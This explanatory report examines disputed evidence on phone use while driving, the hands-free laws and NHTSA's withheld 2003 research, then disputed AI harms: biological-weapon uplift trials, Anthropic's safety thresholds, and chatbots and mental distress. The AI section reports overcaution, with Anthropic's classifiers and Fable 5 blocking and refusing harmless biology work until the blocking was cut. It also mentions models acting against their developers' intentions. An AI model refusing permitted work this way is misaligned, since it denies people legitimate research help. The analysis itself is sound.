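Strayer and colleagues combined three of their experiments to get a firmer figure. Of 120 people, 10 crashed while talking and 2 while only driving, an odds ratio of 5.36. With so few crashes, the confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 25. Even if the ratio is right, the risk ends soon after the call does, whereas alcohol affects the whole journey. Drivers involved in fatal alcohol-related crashes in 2002 averaged twice the legal blood alcohol limit. The slower braking is the most reliable result, and it is more modest than the headline claim.

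### Cameras in cars

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted volunteers' own vehicles with cameras and sensors and let them drive as usual for months. Analysts used the footage to note what drivers were doing in the seconds before each crash or near-crash and, for comparison, during randomly chosen stretches of uneventful driving.

Virginia Tech (2009) reported that dialling and texting made driving substantially riskier, while talking or listening raised the risk much less for car drivers and not at all for truck drivers. A later study of recordings from 13,000 trucks and buses found that drivers who dialled had 3.5 times the odds of a crash, and that talking again did not raise the odds, according to Safety+Health's *Institute releases findings on bus, truck driver distractions*.

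Sheila Klauer and colleagues followed 42 newly licensed teenagers and 109 adults for *Distracted driving and risk of road crashes among novice and experienced drivers* (2014), the best-known comparison of the two groups. Dingus, Guo and Hankey used data from a much larger national project, with more than 3,500 drivers, for *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (2016). Theirs was the first study with enough real crashes (905) to leave out near-crashes. *Risk factors of mobile phone use while driving in Queensland* quotes the 2016 paper's odds ratios for browsing, texting and dialling.

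| Activity | Novices, 2014 | Experienced drivers, 2014 | All drivers, 2016 (crashes only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialling | 8.3 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Reaching for a phone | 7.1 | no clear rise | 4.8 |
| Texting | 3.9 | – | 6.1 |
| Browsing | – | – | 2.7 |
| Talking | no clear rise | no clear rise | 2.2 |

The figures for novices are rough because the study recorded only 167 crashes and near-crashes among them. The confidence interval for dialling, for example, runs from 2.8 to 24.4. The 2014 study also did not separate hand-held from hands-free calls, which the Los Angeles Times' *Texting, dialing while driving raise crash risk, study confirms* (2014) called a major weakness.

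In Virginia Tech's 2016 paper, talking on a hand-held phone raised the crash risk to about 2.2 times the normal level (range 1.6 to 3.1), although people often cite Virginia Tech's work as proof that talking is safe. Talking also takes up far more time than dialling. Drivers in the national project were talking on a hand-held phone in 3.2 percent of the clips of ordinary driving. If the 2.2 estimate is right, those conversations would account for nearly 4 percent of all crashes.

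Other teams analysed the same recordings and disagreed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that talking raised the risk when it excluded tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb (*Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*), so the answer depends partly on what counts as a crash.

### Why the methods disagree

Phone records show only that somebody used the phone. A call in the ten minutes before a crash includes reaching for the handset, dialling or answering, and talking, and the Perth study also counted outgoing text messages. If most of the danger is in handling the phone, a fourfold risk for "a call" and a small risk for "talking" can both be correct. The hands-free results would still need explaining, but drivers with hands-free kits in the 1990s and early 2000s often had to dial by hand too.

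Richard Young, a traffic-safety researcher, has argued that the fourfold figure was too high. Someone who truthfully reports driving at about the same time the day before may have been on the road for only part of the ten-minute comparison period. In 2012 he used satellite-tracking records from ordinary cars to argue that this happens often enough to bring both case-crossover estimates down to about 1. In the Toronto study, if people who drove at all in the comparison period were on the road for half of it on average, the relative risk falls from 4.3 to about 2.1. For it to fall to 1, drivers would have to have been on the road for only about 15 percent of the comparison time. That seems low for people on regular weekday journeys, so the objection probably reduces the estimated effect without eliminating it.

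Drivers also adapt. Farmer and colleagues (2015), in *Relationship of near-crash/crash risk to time spent on a cell phone while driving*, found that people were driving 5 to 6 miles an hour slower than usual around the start of a call. Either they slowed down or they waited until they were already going slowly. Drivers in the simulator could do neither, because the researchers decided when the conversation took place and the car ahead braked about every half-minute. Simulators measure how a conversation affects a driver when a hazard appears, while cameras measure how often conversations and hazards coincide in real life. Dingus, in *Estimating Crash Risk*, similarly objects that both simulators and phone records leave out much of what determines risk on an actual road.

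The filmed studies have their own weakness, because crashes are rare. In the study of trucks and buses, only 1,075 of about 40,000 recorded events were crashes, and the rest were near-crashes or lesser conflicts. Feng Guo, a statistician on the 2014 study, told Insurance Journal (*Cell Phone, Other Distractions Greater Threat to Teen Drivers*, 2014) that mixing crashes with near-crashes gives conservative estimates and that the true risk is probably higher. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, warns that including near-crashes may bias the results. One possible reason is that a near-crash requires the driver to notice the danger and swerve or brake in time, which a distracted driver may fail to do.

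The largest filmed sample, with 905 crashes, could detect a doubling of risk from hand-held calls but not a small increase. If talking made no difference, about 29 of the crashes should have involved a driver on a hand-held call. A 20 percent rise in risk would add about six, which could easily be chance. The volunteers also had no fatal crashes, and hands-free calls were too rare to assess, according to the AAA Foundation, the research charity of an American motoring club.

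### Is the risk from talking below 1?

Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, reexamined the national recordings to find out why Dingus and colleagues had estimated 2.2. He found that many of their talking drivers were also doing something else, such as adjusting a device, while the comparison drivers were only driving. Dingus and colleagues had therefore attributed part of the risk from the other activity to talking. This is a good criticism, and anyone using the 2.2 figure should allow for it.

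His other correction is harder to accept. He removed every clip in which the driver made an error, such as running a stop sign, reasoning that errors cause crashes independently of phones. But a driver deep in conversation may run a stop sign because of the conversation, so removing these clips removes some of the harm the study was meant to measure. With both corrections the odds ratio fell below 1, and when he pooled it with earlier studies he got 0.72 (0.60 to 0.88). Taken literally, this means talking on the phone prevents more than a quarter of crashes. Some of the reduction could be real if people save their calls for quiet roads, but then the roads would be the cause.

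*Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, published by the AAA Foundation in 2018, applied the case-crossover design to the filmed drivers, comparing each one's crash with the same person's ordinary driving in similar traffic and conditions. The cameras showed whether the person was driving, so Young's objection about the comparison period does not apply. Handling the phone multiplied the odds of a crash by 1.83 (1.03 to 3.25) and texting by 2.22 (1.07 to 4.63), while hand-held talking did not raise them significantly. These ratios are much lower than the ones in the table, which suggests that some of the excess risk found earlier came from who uses phones and when.

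### Cheap calls after nine o'clock

Economists have tried to get around differences between drivers who make calls and drivers who don't by looking for something that changes everyone's phone use at once. In the early 2000s, most American phone plans made calls cheap or free from nine o'clock on weekday evenings. Saurabh Bhargava and Vikram Pathania used this as a natural experiment in a 2013 paper. They used one phone company's records and assumed that callers whose signal moved between masts were on the road. At nine o'clock, these people's calls jumped by 7.2 percent. If calls cause crashes, crashes should have jumped too, compared with the years before such plans were common. Bhargava and Pathania found no such change, and calculated that the relative risk could be no higher than 3.0, which rules out the Toronto figure of 4.3.

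The study does not rule out that phone use doubles the risk of a crash. Suppose 5 percent of drivers are on the phone just before 9 p.m. and the relative risk is 4.3. The jump in calls at nine raises the share of drivers on the phone to 5.36 percent, and total crashes rise by only about 1 percent. The two economists could look for such a small change because they had millions of crash records, but a relative risk of 2 would have produced a rise of about a third of 1 percent. The calls that people put off until nine are also probably the least urgent ones, and a relaxed chat on an evening road may be less distracting than a business call at rush hour.

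The general trend in crashes also suggests a lower risk. If 5 percent of drivers are on the phone and phoning multiplies their crash risk by 4.3, there should be about 17 percent more crashes than if nobody phoned. Farmer and colleagues note that crash rates did not rise as phone use grew. Safer cars and roads could have hidden some of the increase, but a fourfold risk is hard to reconcile with both findings. The increase in risk from talking is more likely somewhere between none and a doubling.

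### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

The recordings behind most of these estimates date from 2010 to 2013, before people used phones in cars to watch videos or follow social media. Dialling is the most dangerous activity in the table, but few drivers now dial digit by digit. Ian Reagan of IIHS, whose overview *Distracted driving* covers research up to 2026, puts the risk from handling a phone at two to six times that of undistracted driving. He calls the evidence on talking on the phone mixed.

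In 2024, observers in the United States found that 4.5 percent of drivers stopped at junctions were handling a device, as were 8.7 percent of those who looked younger than 25. If the same share of moving drivers handled phones, this would account for about 4 percent of crashes on the AAA Foundation's estimate of the risk, and 15 percent if handling a phone made a crash five times as likely. Drivers probably pick up their phones more at red lights, so both figures may be too high. In police reports, only 437 deaths in 2024, about 1 percent of all traffic deaths, were in crashes involving phones. Reagan considers such counts almost certainly too low, since drivers seldom volunteer that they were on the phone and the police usually have no other evidence.

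In April 2026 IIHS analysed data from insurers' safe-driving apps and found that drivers handled their phones more when speeding, and more the further they were over the limit. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) put the risk of travelling well above the limit at about 13 times the normal risk. Speed may therefore cause some of the danger that researchers attribute to phones, although a driver who uses a phone while speeding also has less time to look up.

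Carmakers have moved many controls onto touchscreens. There is little direct evidence on how this affects crashes, but the 2016 study linked a more complicated centre console with a higher risk. Strayer and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers were less distracted when using Apple's or Google's simplified phone display than when using five carmakers' own systems.

Voice control is better than manual control on some measures. Drivers who speak their commands look away from the road for shorter periods, and in a simulator study, *A Comparative Study of Accident Risk Related to Speech-Based and Handheld Texting*, dictating a text raised the risk of hitting a braking car less than typing one did. Voice systems vary, though. IIHS found that drivers could enter an address faster with one long spoken command than with several short ones, but they made many more errors with the long command. Nobody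 yet knows how voice control affects the number of crashes.

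## Hands-free laws and the findings the United States government withheld

By the summer of 2003, researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, had concluded that talking on a hands-free phone distracts drivers about as much as talking on a hand-held one. New York was then the only state that banned hand-held calls, but California and others were considering a ban. These laws left hands-free calls legal, and the researchers wanted the government to warn the states that this would not solve the problem. Officials withheld the warning, and the public did not see the full file until 2009.

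### What the researchers had

Three researchers had collected more than 150 studies from around the world, which they summarized in an internal NHTSA document, *Using Wireless Communication Devices While Driving* (2003). They reported "negligible" differences between hand-held and hands-free phones, apart from the effects of handling the device. They acknowledged that experiments in simulators and on test tracks could not measure crash risk directly, and that the Toronto researchers and other epidemiologists had claimed only a statistical association between calls and crashes.

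The researchers nevertheless estimated that about 955 deaths and 240,000 crashes resulted from drivers' phone use in 2002. They took the risk from published studies and assumed that 6 percent of drivers were on the phone at any moment, according to Matt Richtel's 2009 New York Times series, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

The estimate of 955 deaths was cautious. About 43,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so it amounted to 2.2 percent of the total. If 6 percent of drivers are on the phone, that share implies a relative risk of just under 1.4, and the crash figure implies about 1.7. Both are consistent with later studies, which suggest that the increase in risk from talking is somewhere between none and a doubling. The fourfold risk from the Toronto study would have given about 6,500 deaths, and the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis published an estimate of 2,600 a year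 in 2003.

Most police forces did not record whether a driver had been on the phone, so the researchers proposed a long-term study of at least 10,000 drivers to get firmer figures. They also drafted a letter to state governors for the transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, to sign. In the draft, NHTSA advised drivers not to use phones except in an emergency. NHTSA wrote that a ban on hand-held phones "will not be effective since it will not address the problem", and might "erroneously imply that hands-free phones are safe to use while driving".

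The letter recommended public education, vigorous enforcement of existing traffic laws and possibly restrictions on novice drivers, but it did not ask for a ban on all calls. It was too confident in one respect, because New York's law was less than two years old and nobody yet knew how such a law would affect crashes.

### Why nobody sent the letter

Congress had told NHTSA to gather safety data and not to lobby the states. Jeffrey Runge, who ran the agency, told Richtel that he had wanted to send the letter but that officials warned him he could put billions of dollars of funding at risk. He recalled that his advisers did not want to "poke a finger in the eye of the appropriations committee". But John Flaherty, Mineta's chief of staff, said the group at the decisive meeting had found the data too inconclusive, and that Runge himself had called it incomplete and said more research was coming.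 Mineta did not think the research had ever reached his desk.

Runge's account in ABC News' *Consumer Groups* (2009) was closer to Flaherty's. He denied burying the data and said he had worried about "getting out in front without good data". He had also given priority to seat belts, drunk driving and safer SUVs, which he thought would save more lives.

The two accounts are compatible. Runge recalled Flaherty asking whether they had enough evidence "to not create enemies among all the stakeholders". By that test, the evidence a warning needs rises with the number of powerful people it will annoy, so warnings about popular technologies need the most. Incomplete data was a fair reason not to make 955 an official statistic, but a poor reason to withhold summaries of studies that were already in print. NHTSA left those summaries out when it put the bibliography on its website. It also never ran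 the 10,000-driver study, which could have supplied the missing data, and handled a study of 100 cars instead.

Two of the researchers suspected pressure from the phone industry. One of them, Mike Goodman, said the industry had often asked him about the project, but he had no proof that it influenced the decision. Myron Levin, the reporter who first revealed the estimate, thought the decision looked like self-censorship by an agency that expected a fight with Congress (Center for Health Journalism, *Q&A with Myron Levin*, 2009).

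### How the papers came out

The secrecy was never complete. In September 2003 Runge told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents, that a report estimating deaths from drivers' phone use was under review, according to RCR Wireless' *NHTSA analyzes cell-phone use during car crashes*. Levin obtained the estimate and the letter through unofficial channels and described them in the Los Angeles Times' 2008 article *Cellphone law may not make roads safer*.

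The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, then asked NHTSA for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the group's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, NHTSA refused in April 2008 on the grounds that the papers contained officials' internal deliberations, then, after an appeal, released four documents, two of which were already on its website. The group sued that December, arguing that the papers contained facts, not deliberations. NHTSA handed over the rest before a judge had ruled on that argument, and the group dropped the case, according to *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA (II)*, an account by Public Citizen, whose lawyers brought the suit. The two groups published the file on 21 July 2009.

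Clarence Ditlow, director of the Center for Auto Safety, said that people had died because the government withheld the information. That is possible but hard to establish, because by 2009 NHTSA warned on its website that a hands-free call was distracting enough to impair driving, and the main crash studies had been public for years. Joe Simitian, the state senator behind California's hands-free law, said the research would have helped him persuade his colleagues sooner. It might instead have made them harder to persuade, since they would have read in the letter that a law like his would not work.

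### What the lawmakers passed

Simitian introduced his bill in 2001, and it passed in 2006 after repeated defeats. He recalled visiting colleagues before a vote and finding three phone-industry lobbyists in the office. Sprint, AT&T and T-Mobile had lobbied against him, while Verizon Wireless supported the bill. When Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed it, he told drivers to use a headset or a speaker "and you will be fine", the impression the unsent letter had warned against. The law took effect in July 2008, with a $20 fine for a first offence.

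None of the 95 bills on drivers' phone use pending in 28 states in 2008 would have banned all calls. Simitian believed that a full ban would save more lives than a hands-free law but called it "a political nonstarter". Tad Jones, the majority leader of the Oklahoma House, helped to block even a hands-free bill. He wanted more evidence first, and he told Richtel that he spent his two-hour drive home from the Capitol on the phone.

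Texting was easier to ban, and Washington became the first state to do so, in 2007. Utah passed the toughest law after a 19-year-old, Reggie Shaw, drifted across the centre line in 2006 and caused a crash that killed two scientists. Shaw wept as he told legislators that he had not known the dangers of texting while driving. Since 2009 a texting driver who kills someone in Utah has faced up to 15 years in prison.

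Britain's ban, which took effect on 1 December 2003, also covered only hand-held phones, although the Highway Code already advised that it was "far safer not to use any telephone while you are driving". Police can still prosecute a driver on a hands-free call for failing to control the vehicle properly. The penalty for using a hand-held phone has risen from £30 to £200 and six penalty points. In 2019 the High Court upheld the acquittal of a man who had filmed a crash scene while driving past, because the law covered only calls and other communication. The government closed that gap in 2022. It declined a suggestion from MPs on the Transport Committee that it consider banning hands-free calls too.

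The NTSB made the strongest official attempt to go beyond hands-free laws. In August 2010 a young pickup driver in Missouri, who had exchanged 11 text messages in 11 minutes, ran into a lorry, and two school buses then crashed into the wreckage. Two people died. In December 2011 the board called on all 50 states to ban drivers from using portable electronic devices except in emergencies or to help with driving. The proposed ban covered hands-free calls on a mobile phone, but not systems built into the car.

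The NTSB can only make recommendations, and no state adopted the ban. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, had made reducing distracted driving his main cause, but he said within days that hands-free calls were not the big problem. There was also a respectable economic case against a total ban. A 2003 Harvard analysis, which NHTSA's researchers had cited, found that the net benefits of a ban were close to zero and that other safety measures would save lives more cheaply.

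### Did the bans change what drivers do?

Bans on hand-held calls reduce them. *Hand-held cell phone use while driving legislation and observed driver behavior* draws on roadside observations of more than 260,000 American drivers. Where there was no ban, observers saw 4.9 percent of men and 8.0 percent of women talking on a hand-held phone, compared with 2.4 and 3.0 percent where there was a ban. States that pass bans may have more cautious drivers to begin with, but adjusting for age, location, seat-belt use and other factors hardly changed the result. Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports that the earliest bans had large and lasting effects.

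Some of those drivers switch to hands-free phones. *Cellphone laws and teens' calling while driving* cites two earlier studies in which bans reduced hand-held use but increased hands-free use. If the danger comes from the conversation, the part of the reduction due to switching doesn't make driving safer.

Researchers at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio found that teenage drivers reported 55 percent fewer hand-held phone conversations where hand-held calls were banned, but no less texting where texting was banned, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Finds Teen Drivers Ignore Texting Bans; Urges Bans on Hand-held Calls* (2018).

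The table shows how the problem has shifted, using figures from NHTSA's annual roadside survey (*Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024*, 2026). Observers watch drivers stopped at junctions in daylight. The last two columns separate states where police can stop a driver for hand-held use alone from the rest.

| Share of drivers | 2015 | 2024 | 2024, with ban | 2024, without ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
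| Holding a phone to the ear | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Handling a device | 2.2% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% |

The combined share of drivers talking on a handheld phone or tapping and scrolling on one was 6.0 percent in 2015 and 6.4 percent in 2024. Drivers have largely replaced talking with tapping and scrolling, which is more dangerous according to the crash studies. The difference in phone handling between states with and without bans is within the survey's margin of error.

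Arizona's experience is similar. The state banned holding a phone at the wheel, with enforcement from January 2021. IIHS's *Arizona's 'no holding' law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025) reports, using data from insurers' safe-driving apps, that drivers spent 26 percent less time on hand-held calls but that other handling hardly changed. By 2024 drivers were handling their phones more than before. *Evaluation of Arizona's statewide handheld cellphone ban* suggests that the result may have been weak because some Arizona towns already had bans, or because the period before the law was too short for a good comparison. State troopers also wrote fewer tickets each year from 2021 to 2024.

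### Did the bans prevent crashes?

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, tracked monthly insurance claims for collisions involving cars up to three years old in four places, before and after each banned hand-held phone use. It compared the trend with nearby places that had no ban. Claims did not change. Adrian Lund, president of both institutes, found this puzzling, because the laws had reduced hand-held use and several studies had linked phoning to crashes (reported in PropertyCasualty360, 2010).

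A ban on hand-held phones could work and still reduce crashes too little to notice. Suppose that 5 percent of drivers hold a phone to the ear, that this doubles their crash risk, and that a ban makes half of them stop. Total crashes would fall by 2.4 percent. If half of those who stop switch to equally risky hands-free calls, crashes would fall by about 1.2 percent, which ordinary variation in weather and traffic could easily hide. If holding a phone quadrupled the risk and nobody switched, crashes would fall by about 6.5 percent, which would be much easier to detect. HLDI's result is therefore better evidence against a fourfold risk than against the effectiveness of the bans.

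HLDI's study of texting bans in four states found a slight increase in claims (Claims Journal, 2010). Drivers may hide their phones from the police by holding them in their laps, which takes their eyes further from the road. But comparisons with neighbouring states depend heavily on which neighbours are chosen. For Minnesota, HLDI's *Texting Laws and Collision Claim Frequencies* (2010) used Iowa and Wisconsin because the Dakotas had too few insured cars.

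Claims about deaths have varied even more. Before California's law took effect, the Public Policy Institute of California predicted that it would save 300 lives a year, but the forecast relied on data in which deaths had fallen only in bad conditions such as rain or ice (Benton Institute's *Driver Cellphone Bans Questioned*). After six months, the Highway Patrol's preliminary figures showed 200 fewer deaths, a drop of 12.5 percent. But road deaths across the United States fell by 9 to 10 percent in 2008, when petrol prices rose sharply and people drove less, so the law probably accounts for little of the drop. Simitian himself said it was too soon to tell.

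Longer studies are more favourable to hands-free laws. A 2021 study from the Center for Injury Research and Policy, summarised in Jalopnik's *No Touch Laws*, estimated that the laws prevented 140 driver deaths and 13,900 injuries a year from 1999 to 2016. Those 140 deaths are less than half of 1 percent of annual American road deaths, an effect small enough that a short study of insurance claims would miss it. Several other studies found fewer fatal crashes in states with hand-held bans, but Reagan warns that their methods have weaknesses and their estimates differ widely.

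The wording and enforcement of each law probably explain some of the disagreement. IIHS researchers compared rear-end crashes from 2015 to 2019 in California, Oregon and Washington, which broadened their bans during that period, with those in Colorado and Idaho, which did not change their laws. Crash rates fell in Oregon and Washington but not in California. Oregon and Washington banned holding a device, even while stopped at a light. California banned "holding and using" one, so a driver could admit to holding a phone but deny using it. Enforcement may also have differed. Convictions for distracted driving in Oregon rose by 50 percent in 2018 and a further 27 percent in 2019, according to IIHS's *More sweeping cellphone laws reduce crash rates*. Three states are too few to separate the effects of wording and enforcement.

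### The law and the deaths in 2026

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents the states' road-safety offices, counts 33 states that ban all drivers from using hand-held phones and 49 that ban texting. Reagan counts 32 states with hand-held bans. In 31 of the association's 33, police can stop a driver just for using a hand-held phone. No state bans all phone use by all drivers.

Distraction contributed to 3,208 deaths in 2024, about 8 percent of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026). Police reports mentioned a phone in crashes that killed 437 of these people, the highest figure in the five years that the agency lists, though the lowest was 397. This is less than half the researchers' estimate for 2002, but the researchers calculated how many deaths phones probably caused, while the 437 are deaths in crashes where a police officer recorded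 a phone. Every state except Connecticut and New Hampshire now has some category for distraction on its crash form, but drivers still have reason not to admit they were distracted.

NHTSA once withheld a calculated figure because it was not definitive enough, but it now publishes one beside the official count. This estimate, based on filmed driving, attributes 29 percent of all crashes to distraction and 6 percent to phones. On that basis, distraction killed 10,546 people in 2019. If phones also caused 6 percent of deaths, they would have killed about 2,350 people in 2024, more than five times the number in the police reports.

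### Why the law stops at the hand

A police officer can see a phone at a driver's ear, but a driver on a hands-free call looks like one who is singing or talking to a passenger. Even texting is hard to prove, because the driver can claim to have been dialling. In Shaw's case, investigators needed six months to get the phone records. Many states have therefore moved towards banning drivers from holding a phone at all, since an officer can see whether they are holding one.

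Difficulty of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation. The Governors Highway Safety Association counts 36 states that ban all phone use by novice drivers, including hands-free calls that the police cannot see. Large employers such as DuPont, ExxonMobil and Shell have imposed the same rule on their staff. Legislators were willing to pass a hard-to-enforce rule that applied mainly to teenagers, but not one that applied to most of their voters and to themselves. Reagan does report that the earliest laws for novices changed teenagers' behaviour less than laws for all drivers did, perhaps because they were harder to enforce.

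Hands-free laws also suited the companies. Levin cites estimates that drivers once used 40 percent of all mobile-phone minutes, so a ban on calls at the wheel would have cost the networks billions of dollars. By 2009 Ford was selling a $395 voice-control system as a safety feature. LaHood's summit on distracted driving that year concentrated on texting.

The compromise has proved more defensible than NHTSA's researchers expected, since footage from cameras in cars has shown that handling a phone is much more dangerous than talking on one. But legislators chose it before they had most of that evidence, and the earliest laws dealt with handheld calls rather than use of the screen.

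Technology in phones could enforce limits on drivers that the police cannot. In 2009 Robert Foss, a road-safety researcher at the University of North Carolina, doubted that banning calls would achieve much by itself, and some researchers wanted technology that would disable drivers' phones. In 2017 Apple added a feature that silences notifications while the owner is driving, but in an IIHS survey only about one iPhone owner in five had set it to switch on automatically.

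## Three AI harms whose evidence is disputed

Arguments about serious harm from AI mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is one at the end of 2026. Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers may ask a model exam questions, compare volunteers who have its help with volunteers who don't, or give it a chance to break a rule and see whether it does. Anthropic publishes its results with each major release in a long document called a system card.

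An AI evaluation is a little like a driving-simulator study, in that researchers control the conditions but somebody still has to judge how far the results apply in the real world. Companies, scientists and critics disagree about this for three feared harms: help with biological weapons, damage to users' mental health, and models that act against their developers' intentions.

### Help with biological weapons

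Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and some fear that a chatbot could teach many more. Frontier models already beat experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. But much laboratory skill is practical, and people usually learn it by watching a colleague, so a written test cannot show whether a beginner with a chatbot would succeed in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against misuse switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that imitate the stages of making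 a virus, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

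Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled success rate from such a low base, they would have needed about 300 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

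They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It suggests that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). A large benefit to novices is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The Japanese and Korean rat experiments similarly made a large effect on heart tumours unlikely without ruling out a modest one.

How far this holds for later models depends on why the novices failed. Some of the difficulty was manual, and a better chatbot may not help much with that. But the models also gave wrong technical details, which are hard for a beginner to notice, and newer models are likely to make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". A study that found no harm from older phones is, if anything, stronger evidence that newer phones are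 safe, because they expose their users to less radiation, whereas newer AI models are more capable than the ones the novices used.

Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, without waiting for a trial of this kind. According to the model's *System card*, the company could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that watch conversations and block dangerous ones. A month later Hong's team gave novices models from the same series without the classifiers, and the models did not help them significantly. This result does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary, since the trial could easily have missed a real benefit and the company was also preparing for stronger models.

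Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher, CB-2, if it could help experts make new weapons of these kinds. Hong's trial is relevant only to the lower threshold, because a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The table shows what Anthropic decided about its main releases of autumn 2026.

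| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 crossed; CB-2 not, with some uncertainty | Extra safeguards on Fable, the public version |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | CB-1 crossed; CB-2 not | Same safeguards as Fable |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not crossed | Safeguards on Fable; Mythos for approved organisations |

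Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 pair covers the first of these decisions, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how biomedical researchers can apply for the less restricted version.

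Anthropic has found it harder to judge whether its models reach the higher threshold. When it released the earlier Mythos 5, it called its decision much less clear than for previous models, and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out how heavily the company relies on evaluations that need human participants. Human trials are the most realistic kind, but they are slow. Hong's team published six months after its last session, while Anthropic made the three releases in the table within ten weeks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed that the model was below the higher threshold but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

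Anthropic's own evidence points the other way from Hong's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that "we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", meaning trials that measure how much a model helps people. He added that Anthropic had blocked what may have been real attempts to misuse its models for weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the statement. Outsiders cannot easily weigh this evidence against Hong's trial, because Anthropic runs its own trials and decides what to publish about them. Hong's trial was not wholly independent either. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped to fund it and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

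The precaution has also blocked too much in some places and been absent in others. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology conversations that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve medicine or weapons. The same month, it came to light that the classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. This large gap lasted for the first eleven months of the policy, and nobody outside the company could see it.

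### Chatbots and mental distress

Chatbots are available at any hour and tend to agree with their users. Some psychiatrists and parents fear that long conversations with them can deepen loneliness, feed delusions or encourage suicide. Some earlier studies found that chatbots made people less lonely, at least for a while, but others found that some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, became dependent on it and felt obliged to look after its supposed needs.

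*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial run by researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Then they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

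Voice at first seemed better than text because its users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The finding that drew the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

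That last finding is the weakest evidence of harm. The researchers randomly assigned the topic and the voice, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could compare ways of using ChatGPT but could not show whether using it was worse than not using it. The researchers wrote that high usage alone cannot explain the outcomes.

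In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These numbers count troubled people who use ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to their trouble. According to a federal survey, about 1.4 percent of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year. If each of them planned for about five weeks, roughly 0.13 percent of adults would be doing so in any given week, close to OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough, because the five weeks are a guess and ChatGPT has users around the world. Still, OpenAI's figure is about what one might expect if chatbots had no effect. Even so, many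 people in danger are talking to a chatbot, so it matters how it answers them.

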